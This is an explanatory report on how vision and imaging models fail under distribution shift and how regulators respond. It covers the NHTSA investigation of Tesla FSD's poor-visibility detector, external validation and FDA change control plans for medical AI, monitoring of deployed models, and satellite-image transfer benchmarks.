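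The manufacturer has to define the operational design domain (ODD) in terms that somebody can measure or verify, so "good weather" would not be enough. The system must prevent a user from switching it on outside the ODD. It must also recognise when a condition no longer holds, or soon won't, and then hand over to a person or bring the car to a safe stop. Being able to detect bad conditions is therefore a separate requirement from being able to drive in them.

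The rules have two legal forms. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union's states, the United Kingdom and Japan. Members that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals. It will not be in force before early 2027, because members first have six months in which they may object.

The other form is a Global Technical Regulation, made under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. A country that votes for such a regulation must start its own adoption procedure but does not have to complete it. The regulation binds carmakers in the United States only if the government writes it into federal rules.

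In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after the sale by investigating possible defects. When NHTSA began examining Tesla's FSD in 2024, no federal regulations dealt specifically with autonomous vehicles, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024).

The new UN rules would not cover a Level 2 system like FSD, even in countries that apply them, because the driver remains in charge. A separate regulation from 2024, No. 171, covers such systems.

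### How many miles a safety claim needs

A manufacturer would have to drive a very large number of miles to show by mileage alone that its cars are safe, and so avoid most of this argument.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

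$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles. To show that a system causes fewer than one per 100 million, a manufacturer needs the bound $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of miles driven without a death, to be at most $1/100{,}000{,}000$, so $n$ must be at least 300 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

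Every death during the test increases the distance:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show fewer than 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Systems that are safer than the limit also often fail the test. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death ($e^{-1.5}$), and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

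Supporting a claim about a particular condition takes much more driving. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, a manufacturer has to cover 30 billion miles to collect 300 million in fog.

An overall average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose that a system causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in clear weather and 20 in fog. The total is

$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 20 \approx 0.7$$

deaths per 100 million miles. The system meets the overall target, although it is 40 times as dangerous in fog as in clear weather.

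A large fleet covers such distances quickly. In a post that NHTSA lists in a July 2026 letter to Tesla, the company said its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, about 206 million miles a day, the fleet would drive 300 million miles in about a day and a half and 30 billion in about five months.

But these are miles driven in Teslas, including those that people drove themselves, and only miles with the system engaged count as evidence about it. In principle, the count also restarts with every software update, unless the company can show that the new version is at least as safe. The company also has to know which miles were foggy and which crashes happened in fog, and Tesla's records are inadequate for this.

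### The Tesla investigation

On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Fortune. Tesla reported the crash to the regulator seven months later, on 27 June 2024, under an order that requires all carmakers to report such crashes.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The agency had four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, including the one in Arizona. It initially described the possible defect broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

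During the evaluation, the agency narrowed its concern to Tesla's degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 the company began to move to cameras alone. It developed the detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The count had risen to nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

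In the crashes it had reviewed, the detector reacted too late or not at all, and Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same kind. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This resembles a problem Amodei and colleagues had warned of, in which a model and its safety check fail together.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

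Nine crashes are weak evidence of how often the detector fails, because when it works, the driver takes over, no crash occurs and nobody files a report. A collection of crashes will therefore contain mostly failures even if the detector is good. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with the system engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

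### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, many for figures that crash reports can't supply. The agency asks for the number of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks for the confidence threshold at which each version reacts, and the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust.

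In response to the requests, Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Tesla also has to list any conditions that the system cannot recognise.

These intervals are critical because fog leaves little time to react. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres per second, so it reaches a stationary vehicle that becomes visible at 100 metres in about 3.4 seconds. An alert that depends on noticing a missed object would come too late, so the detector has to react to the fog itself, well before an obstacle appears.

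In the letter, the agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its audible chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It also requests information about Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which can make the car brake or slow down for no reason, and about any correct detections lost as a result.

Poor visibility is rare, so even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, as a disease detector does in general screening. Drivers learn to ignore such a warning. Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but also makes the detector miss more fog.

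The agency has also asked for the reasoning behind the design. One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. In ISO 21448 terms, the issue is whether glare and fog were known unsafe scenarios when Tesla gave up radar, and what Tesla did about them. Tesla must also provide its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would allow crash rates to be calculated.

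Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The law allows fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the requests about the radar document, the crash details and the false detections. The extension did not cover the requests for the detector's error counts and alert times.

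The case was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a defect finding. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would end by about September 2027. NHTSA then either closes the case or seeks a recall. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla refuses to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

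### Tesla's position

Tesla's main argument is that FSD is a driver-assistance system and the driver is responsible. Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, and states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On this view, the driver is expected to compensate when a camera loses sight of the road in fog.

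The company also says it has improved the technology. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the capability. The claim is partly plausible, because glare saturates the processed image before it saturates the raw sensor data, so working from less processed data could recover some detail. It would help less with thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

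Tesla's public statements do not match its manuals, which weakens the argument about the driver. In its letter, the agency lists 15 of the company's messages and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about FSD's problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

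The agency had raised a similar conflict with Tesla the year before. Topka (2025), its director of defect investigations, asked about a function that appeared to suggest FSD to drowsy drivers, although Tesla had told the agency that FSD needs an attentive driver at all times.

A driver who believes the car can manage fog has less reason to watch closely in it. The agency thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. Drivers can compensate only for limitations they notice in time, so the warning is part of the safety design at Level 2. Tesla could reasonably reply that anyone looking through the windscreen can see fog, but that argument is weaker for glare that affects a camera more than the driver's eyes, or for condensation inside a camera housing, which Electrek reports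 as a problem in Teslas.

### Scoring a detector of bad conditions

The possible defect is that a system fails to notice when its vision is degraded, which accuracy benchmarks do not measure. Suppose two models each process 1,000 foggy frames and fail on 100. Model A flags 95 of its failures as unreliable, along with 45 frames it got right. Model B flags nothing. Both are 90% accurate, but Model A leaves 5 failures unflagged and Model B leaves all 100.

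Researchers usually compare adaptation methods on ACDC, a set of street photographs in fog, night, rain and snow, by mIoU, which gives a model no credit for marking unclear regions as uncertain. The makers of ACDC also provided a score that does, but the usual comparisons leave it out. A method could therefore rise in the ranking by gaining a point of mIoU, even if it became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

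A test of the detector itself would have to measure how many impaired stretches of road it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how early it reacts. This needs far less driving than a test of crash rates. By the same arithmetic as before, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 foggy stretches without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A fleet of test cars could collect that many in a season or two.

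The test, however, requires an independent measurement of visibility, for example from a roadside visibility meter or a second kind of sensor, because labels based on the car's own cameras would repeat the cameras' errors. The 3,000 stretches also have to be independent and representative. Stretches recorded in fog on the same coastal road every morning provide much less evidence than the same number of independent stretches, and a detector that passed on fog may still miss smoke.

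## Clinical validation of imaging models and the control of later changes

Carmakers can list fog as an operating condition because it is visible. The conditions that make a medical imaging model less accurate are often scanner settings, and the images still look normal to the doctors who read them. Makers of medical software therefore rely on external validation, which means testing a model on data from an institution, device, period or population not used in its development.

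### Why hospitals differ

Hospitals own different scanners and use them differently. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that the radiation dose, the filter used to build the image from raw data, and the delay between contrast injection and scanning affect how a model reads a CT scan. MRI images vary with the manufacturer, the pulse sequence and the coil that picks up the signal. Borra, Dey and colleagues cite a study of 5,478 prostate examinations from 13 European centres, in which models' AUC was 0.05 lower on average when the manufacturer or the protocol differed from the one in training.

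Patients also differ between sites. A referral hospital sees more advanced disease than a screening clinic, and when a disease is more or less common, the share of alarms that are correct changes even if the detector works exactly as before. Developers often take their labels from doctors' reports, which follow local habits. One hospital may record a faint line as a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) where another would not mention it. A model that learned one hospital's habit then scores lower at the other without having misread any images.

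### Shortcuts

A model can also learn features that are associated with disease at one hospital but not elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else standing up. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the portable X-ray and 120 of them are sick, while 40 of the 800 who stand are sick. A model that labels every portable image abnormal and every other image normal would catch 120 of the 160 sick patients (75%) and correctly identify 760 of the 840 healthy ones (90%), without using any information about the lungs.

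A model that flags patients because their images came from a portable machine shows shortcut learning. Testing it on held-back images from the same hospital can't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, the same model would flag every patient.

Some shortcuts use patient characteristics such as race. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models which rely on such cues do worse in new settings. Models that relied less on them tended to keep both their accuracy and their fairness.

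A study of breast masses suggests that shortcuts do not explain most failures, so developers may not be able to fix most of them by making a model use the right part of the image. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a model called IAIA-BL, which compares the edge of a mass with examples it has learned and then estimates whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists had traced the edges of some training masses, and the training procedure used these outlines to reduce the model's reliance on the surrounding tissue.

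The model came from Duke University. Moffett and colleagues tested it on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes mammography software. To check which part of the image the model responded to, they measured the fraction of its strongest response that fell inside the region containing the mass.

| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response inside the marked region | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
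| AUC for the type of edge | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

IAIA-BL focused on the right region at all three sites but misclassified the edges at two of them. The edges may look different on other machines, or radiologists elsewhere may label them differently. Performance fell about as much for two comparison models, one of them an ordinary network without guidance on where to look.

In predicting whether a mass was malignant, the models' AUC fell by 0.12 on average. This figure is uncertain because the Duke and Emory test sets had only 49 and 58 patients, and the confidence intervals overlapped at all sites. Almost all the masses outlined in the iCAD collection were cancerous, so it is also a poor test of whether a model can tell cancer from harmless masses.

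### Four kinds of external validation

Researchers distinguish external tests by what they change:

- **Temporal validation** uses later patients from the same place.
- **Geographic validation** uses another hospital, region or country.
- **Device validation** uses another make of scanner or another protocol.
- **Population validation** uses patients of a different age, ethnicity, severity of disease or reason for the examination.

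A model can pass one kind of validation test and fail another. The mammography software in St. Gallen did well on Siemens and GE machines but badly on a Philips machine in the same canton. A test in a new country whose clinics all used Siemens machines would have missed the problem. In London, Google's system passed a temporal test when measured by AUC, but its old cut-off flagged far too many women.

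Patients' age can affect a model's performance as much as equipment does. Suleman and colleagues include a study by Harper and colleagues of a network that detects neck fractures on CT. In older trauma patients, it caught 86% of fractures, compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among 100 patients without a fracture, that means 30 false alarms instead of 6. A hospital that tested the network only on young adults would not have seen this increase.

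Most external tests change several things at once, so failures are hard to explain. All the Emory mammograms in Moffett's study came from Hologic machines, about four-fifths of the Duke test images came from GE machines, and different radiologists labelled the two sets. A pass is also hard to interpret, because a new scanner might lower a model's scores while a sicker population raises them, and the two effects could cancel out at one hospital but not at the next.

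Testing every combination separately is usually impractical for rare diseases. Suppose a maker of breast-screening software wants to cover five scanner makes, three age groups and four regions, or 60 combinations. To estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, it needs roughly 50 cancers in each. At 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, that means 10,000 examinations per combination and 600,000 in all. The tests still could not include scanners released afterwards. A hospital that checks a model on its own patients needs far fewer images, because it has to cover only its own combination.

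### How much performance falls

Suleman and colleagues report that, in a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% did worse on external data than on internal data, and the performance of nearly a quarter fell by at least 0.10.

Suleman and colleagues reviewed work published between January 2022 and June 2025 and found only six studies of CT or MRI that met their criteria.

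| Task | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | AUC 0.91, specificity 87.2% | AUC 0.90, specificity 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95, specificity 68% | AUC 0.91, specificity 67% |
| Bone metastases, CT | accuracy 92.3% | accuracy 91.1% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.93 |
| Disease of the nasopharynx, MRI | AUC 0.92, specificity 91% | AUC 0.88, specificity 92.8% |
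| Neck fractures, CT | specificity 94% | specificity 70% |

The median loss of AUC was small, at about 0.03. The review also highlights a drop in specificity of up to 24 points, but that figure comes from the neck-fracture study alone. Specificity rose in two of the other three studies that reported it. The neck-fracture study had only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so its 70% result has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

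The two reviews are compatible. Most models perform worse on external data, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. A small drop would be normal even without distribution shift, because developers tend to choose the version that did best on their internal data, and part of that version's lead is luck. The large drops are the dangerous ones, and a hospital can't tell from an average whether its own model will have one.

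The multiple sclerosis study also tested a remedy, which was to add synthetic lesions generated by a second network to the training images. This raised the external AUC from 0.84 to 0.93. The gain is about three times the median loss, but it comes from a single study. The models for prostate cancer and bone metastases, which both used data from many centres, lost little performance.

Both reviews count only models that were tested elsewhere. Suleman and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned external or multicentre validation, but at the first screening they discarded 211 of 318 records because the work contained none. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers 213 studies published up to March 2026, of which 18.8% had external validation. The classification studies had an average AUC of 0.96.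 None of the 213 studies measured how much performance drops with noise, lower resolution or a change of site.

Eye disease detection is similar. In *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026) report that some models reach about 99% accuracy on a public set of retinal scans from a single source but have not been tested on data from elsewhere. They consider screening for diabetic eye disease the closest to clinical use, and say models that work across different devices are at the research stage.

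### Retraining for a new hospital

If a model does badly at a new hospital, its maker could retrain it on images from there. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, tested this on models that detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays, using public collections from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington. For each site, they trained five copies of the same network and averaged their predictions. They then tested each model at the other two sites, retrained it on 5,000 images from the new site, and tested it again at both the new site and the old one. They measured performance by AUC.

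| Trained at | Moved to | New site, before | New site, after retraining | Old site, before | Old site, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.853 | 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 | 0.835 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.878 | 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.739 |
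| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.691 |

Wu and colleagues report that the largest loss at a new site was 0.18, but the scores in the last row imply about 0.19. Retraining improved the score in all six cases, by 0.075 on average and by up to 0.23. After retraining, the model from another site in the last row matched one trained at Beth Israel from the start, which scored 0.879.

At the original site, however, the retrained models lost 0.176 on average, more than twice their gain at the new one. Wu and colleagues updated every parameter on the new images alone, which makes forgetting likely. In the street-scene experiments, fine-tuning on a few target images also caused some forgetting, and mixing in other training data mostly prevented it. A maker could likewise try retraining on old and new images together.

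Whether the loss matters depends on how the maker distributes the model. If Beth Israel runs its own copy, that copy's performance at NIH doesn't matter to Beth Israel. But the maker then has a different model at every hospital, each with its own test results and future updates. If the maker keeps a single model for all customers, retraining it to work better at one hospital can make it work worse at others.

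Part of the gain may come from matching local reporting standards rather than from medical improvement. Wu and colleagues list these standards among the differences between the three collections, so a retrained model may partly have learned which faint lines the local doctors call a pneumothorax.

### Locked models and change control plans

Regulators have mostly dealt with this by not letting models change. A locked model keeps the same parameters until its maker issues an update. In the United States, an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

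Makers rarely report retraining their models under these rules. Wu and colleagues traced 416 AI devices through FDA documents up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of them, mostly by adding functions or marketing claims, and reported retraining the model on new data for only six. For three of those six, the documents did not give the amount of new data. More models may have been retrained, since makers can make minor changes without a submission and only have to document them internally. Wu and colleagues suspect that new features attract more customers than better accuracy does.

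In 2022 Congress created a way around repeated submissions, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same division:

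1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, evaluate the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

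A maker can use a plan to retrain a model on more data, to support another make of scanner, or to cover a subgroup of patients for whom it lacked data, but not to change what the device is for. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

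A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals if it explains which local conditions justify a change. This matters for the pneumothorax result because Wu and colleagues had noted that the 510(k) rules of the time did not allow retraining for a single site.

When another company claims that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan, the law requires it to compare the product with the version of the device that existed before any changes under that plan. This guards against standards slipping a little with each update.

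### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. There are more than 200 related lung diseases, and telling them apart can require a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Some of its authors are from IMVARIA.

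The planned modification was a second network that uses the scan and the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the second network's output with that of the original network, which uses only the scan. The FDA's examples of suitable changes include adding an input such as age.

The protocol required the developers to keep training and test patients separate. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to the old version, which meant ruling out a loss of 10 percentage points or more in either measure.

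Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as having two parts, the list of changes and the protocol, and mention no separate impact assessment. But their design includes a precaution that belongs in one. The software falls back on version 1 if a patient's lung measurement is missing, which happened for 29 of the 300 test patients.

Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 and version 1 identified 34. Version 2 correctly cleared 191 of the other 217 patients, and version 1 cleared 188. The gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so the update passed the test, but the data don't show that it is better. The 10-point margin is generous, because version 1 had a sensitivity of 41% and a loss of that size would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it finds.

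More important for distribution shift, the 300 patients' records came from two American centres and dated from 2005 to 2018. The same patients had already been used to test version 1. Comparing two versions on one fixed set is an efficient way to check that an update broke nothing, but it doesn't show how the model performs on scanners or patients since 2018. A company that tests update after update on the same patients will also tend to keep the updates that happen to work well on them.

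Version 1's results show why outside tests matter. Its sensitivity was 67% on its developers' validation data but 41% on these 300 patients. Thick or unsuitable scans explain some of the drop, since sensitivity was 55% on the thin-slice scans its makers designed it for.

### Uptake and a refused exemption

Few companies have followed IMVARIA. Most makers of AI devices do not use change control plans, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Health Forum). The researchers see this as a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A plan takes work before the maker has sold anything, and the maker must already know which changes it will want.

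In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption from 510(k) review for four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on scans. A maker could have released a new product without this review if it already had clearance for a similar one and a robust plan for monitoring after sale, as Serebrov (2026) reports in *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*. The request mattered because the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

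The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinics without review. It also pointed out that developers train most imaging models only on past records and that prospective trials are scarce.

The FDA denied an exemption request for radiology AI devices in a letter of 1 April 2026. Its reasons were variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Variable performance is largely the external validation problem. Earlier clearance shows that a manufacturer once built an adequate model, but a new model with new training data can have new weaknesses.

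Recalls also give some reason for caution. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that, of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 were involved in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. It is unclear how many of the recalls involved distribution shift.

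### Devices that update themselves

By late 2024, the US had not authorised any device that keeps learning by itself in use, and it seems to have authorised none since. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues wrote in *AEGIS* (October 2026) that marketed medical AI is "generally locked" after authorisation. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,500 medical AI devices.

The rules do not forbid automatic changes. The FDA wrote in 2024 that it "will consider" plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggested that makers limit how far such updates can go. But a plan also has to specify how the maker will test each change before releasing it. A system that retrains every month and installs the new version only if it passes a fixed test could meet this requirement, but test-time adaptation would be hard to fit to it because it leaves no time for a test between updates.

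In the European Union, medical AI must satisfy both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act, which treats most AI devices that need outside certification as high-risk. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the American plan, though the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, and Afdideh and colleagues find no EU procedure equivalent to the FDA's. Until there are clearer standards, Khan and Saeed (2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*) would treat any retraining that alters clinically relevant documented performance as substantial. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products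 such as medical devices (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Monitoring a model without prompt labels

A locked model in a changing hospital needs regular checks. The direct method is to compare its output with the correct diagnoses, but these arrive slowly. Suppose a screening clinic reads 1,000 mammograms a month, 5 of which show cancer. On average, a detector that catches 90% of cancers misses one every two months, and a detector that catches 66% misses about 1.7 a month. Even with every diagnosis available, one month of results would not reliably distinguish the two.

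Hospitals can watch the model's output instead. Factories have long used control charts for this, which raise a signal when a rate moves further from its usual value than chance would explain. If the model normally flags a share $p$ of images and the clinic reads $n$ images a month, the usual limits are

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 6.3\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the limits are 4.0% and 8.6%. In the older London data, a newer Hologic machine raised the flagging rate from 6.3% to 10.9%. Such a chart would probably have shown this change within a month.

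The chart can't show what caused a change, since a rise may come from the scanner or from more disease among the patients. It also needs a sound baseline. A clinic that had only ever used the St. Gallen software on a Philips machine would have seen a steady, low rate from the first day, so the chart would have raised no alarm.

Another approach compares incoming data with older data. Afdideh and colleagues tested one such measure on records of intensive-care patients from two hospitals. It applies a standard statistical test to each of 34 measurements, such as temperature, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. The drift score is, in effect, the share of the 34 whose distribution has changed. The score distinguished the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.82 in batches of 25 patients and 1.00 in batches of 100 or more. At their chosen threshold, the method raised no false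 alarms, and it caught every change once batches reached 500 patients.

For chest X-rays, researchers have combined scanner settings, image features computed by a network and the model's own outputs (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*).

Monitoring the inputs can raise an alarm over a new scanner that does not worsen the model's performance. It also misses concept shift, such as a change in diagnostic criteria, because the images stay the same. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that their score detects only changes in the inputs.

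Chow and colleagues also describe running two additional models alongside the one in use and monitoring for growing disagreement among them. This method needs no labels, but models trained on similar data may all fail on the same new scanner while still agreeing with one another.

In practice, monitoring is much simpler. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, 10 in Europe and 6 in the United States, between April and June 2024. The most common form of monitoring was manually comparing the software's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer, and most of the AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The radiologists' main complaints were that they lacked time and money and did not know how to design a process that would work for many different products. Some said vendors could not meaningfully monitor their own software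 or give clear instructions for monitoring it.

The sample is small and not random. Chow and colleagues invited 36 people with a known interest in the subject, and the interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants. These radiologists probably monitor more than most. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

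If the radiologist saw the software's result before writing the report that is used as the correct answer, some of the agreement between them comes from the software. When the model's performance drifts, a radiologist who trusts it may make the same errors, and the comparison would not reveal them. Having doctors read a sample of cases without the software would avoid this, but it would add work for departments that already say they have no time.

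Slow decline in performance is also hard to report. The FDA's database collects reports of individual adverse events. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which concluded that drift cannot appear in the database because it does not count as an adverse event. Professional bodies have begun to set up registries. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists runs a voluntary one that records where hospitals use AI but holds no performance data. The American College of Radiology has launched one meant to track performance across the US.

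## Satellite imagery and the transfer of models between places

Unlike hospitals, which eventually learn the correct diagnosis for most of their patients, people who map forests from satellite images may never learn what is on most of the land they map, because checking requires sending people there. Researchers therefore train a model in places with ground data and apply it in places without it, which is called spatial transfer.

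Satellites photograph nearly all land repeatedly, so unlabelled images of the target domain almost always exist. This gives map-makers an advantage over carmakers, because they can measure how those images differ from the training images before trusting a prediction.

### What changes between images of the Earth

A wheat field is green in spring and bare in autumn, and a town can double in size within ten years. Building and farming also differ between regions. Koh and colleagues give the example of roofs. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers have used thatch roofs to identify poorer households and metal roofs to identify richer ones. In another country, a metal roof may be a sign of poverty, so the same image would need a different label. This is called concept shift.

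Sensors differ too. Some satellites record only visible light, while others add infrared bands or use radar. A Landsat pixel covers 30 by 30 metres, and the sharpest commercial images have pixels of about 0.3 metres, so one Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 10,000 commercial ones.

Matching the resolution of a model's pretraining images does not necessarily help. Marsocci, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PANGAEA*, a benchmark for models of satellite images. They coarsened land-cover images of China from 2-metre pixels to the resolution on which three models had been pretrained, and all three performed worse. The mIoU of one, CROMA, fell from 51.8 to 21.1 because the coarser images had lost the detail that separates similar classes.

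The available data are also unevenly spread. Marsocci and colleagues cite a survey in which only a quarter of Earth-observation datasets covered the whole world. Europe accounted for 21%, North America for 18%, Africa for 5% and South America for 4%.

### The satellite tasks in WILDS

Two tasks in the 2020 benchmark WILDS measured how much such changes reduced the performance of the models of the time. In one, a network classified satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained it on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested it on images of other locations, taken either in the same years or from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy in percent was as follows.

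| Region | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |

Africa had one of the two highest regional accuracies on the older images and by far the lowest on the newer ones. A test on the older images alone would not have revealed this weakness. Africa had few training images, but so did Oceania, where accuracy held up much better. Koh and colleagues suspect that African towns and land use changed more over the period. The mix of categories in Africa is also unusual, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

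To check whether the newer images were just harder, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 or later, and ran it on the same test set. Its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, so at least 16 points of the drop came from out-of-date training data.

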